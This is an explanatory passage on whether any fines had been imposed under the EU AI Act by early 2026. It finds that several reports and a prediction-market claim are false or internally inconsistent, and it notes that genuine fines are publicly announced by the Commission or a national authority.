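Official statements agree. When the rules for new models took effect in August 2025, the European Commission said it could penalise providers only from August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The Commission announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, and in December a spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information. A smaller warning sign is that 14 February 2026 was a Saturday, an unlikely day for the Commission to announce its first fines under a new law.

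National authorities could not plausibly have imposed the fines instead, because their enforcement rules had no early start date either (Simmons & Simmons, *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*). Also, no authority can fine a company for breaking a duty that does not yet apply.

Another false report, Regulatory Intelligence Desk's *EU AI Act Enforcement Rollout* (2026), is vaguer. It answers "Yes" to whether any company has been fined, but describes only warnings, investigations and "formal proceedings" against unnamed organisations. It is dated 13 March 2026, yet it claims that authorities in Germany, France and Spain had reported more than 340 investigations in the first quarter of 2026, which still had over two weeks to run.

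Some errors may come from confusing the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA). In January 2026, TokenRing's *The Brussels Reckoning* (2026) reported investigations of X and Meta under the AI Act, seven months before the Commission had the power to investigate model providers. The Commission did open a case about X's chatbot Grok that month, but under the DSA.

Forecasts can be unreliable in the same way. A Sparkco document on using prediction markets to guide investments cites 80% odds on Polymarket, where people bet real money, that AI Act enforcement would begin in 2025. There is no sign elsewhere that this market existed. The document also gives a 30% chance that enforcement would begin in early 2026, which is inconsistent because the two chances add up to 110%.

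A real fine should be easy to verify. When the Commission fined Apple, Meta, Google and X, it publicly announced the company, the amount and the law breached. A report of an AI Act fine is not good evidence of one unless it names the company and matches a statement from the Commission or a national authority.
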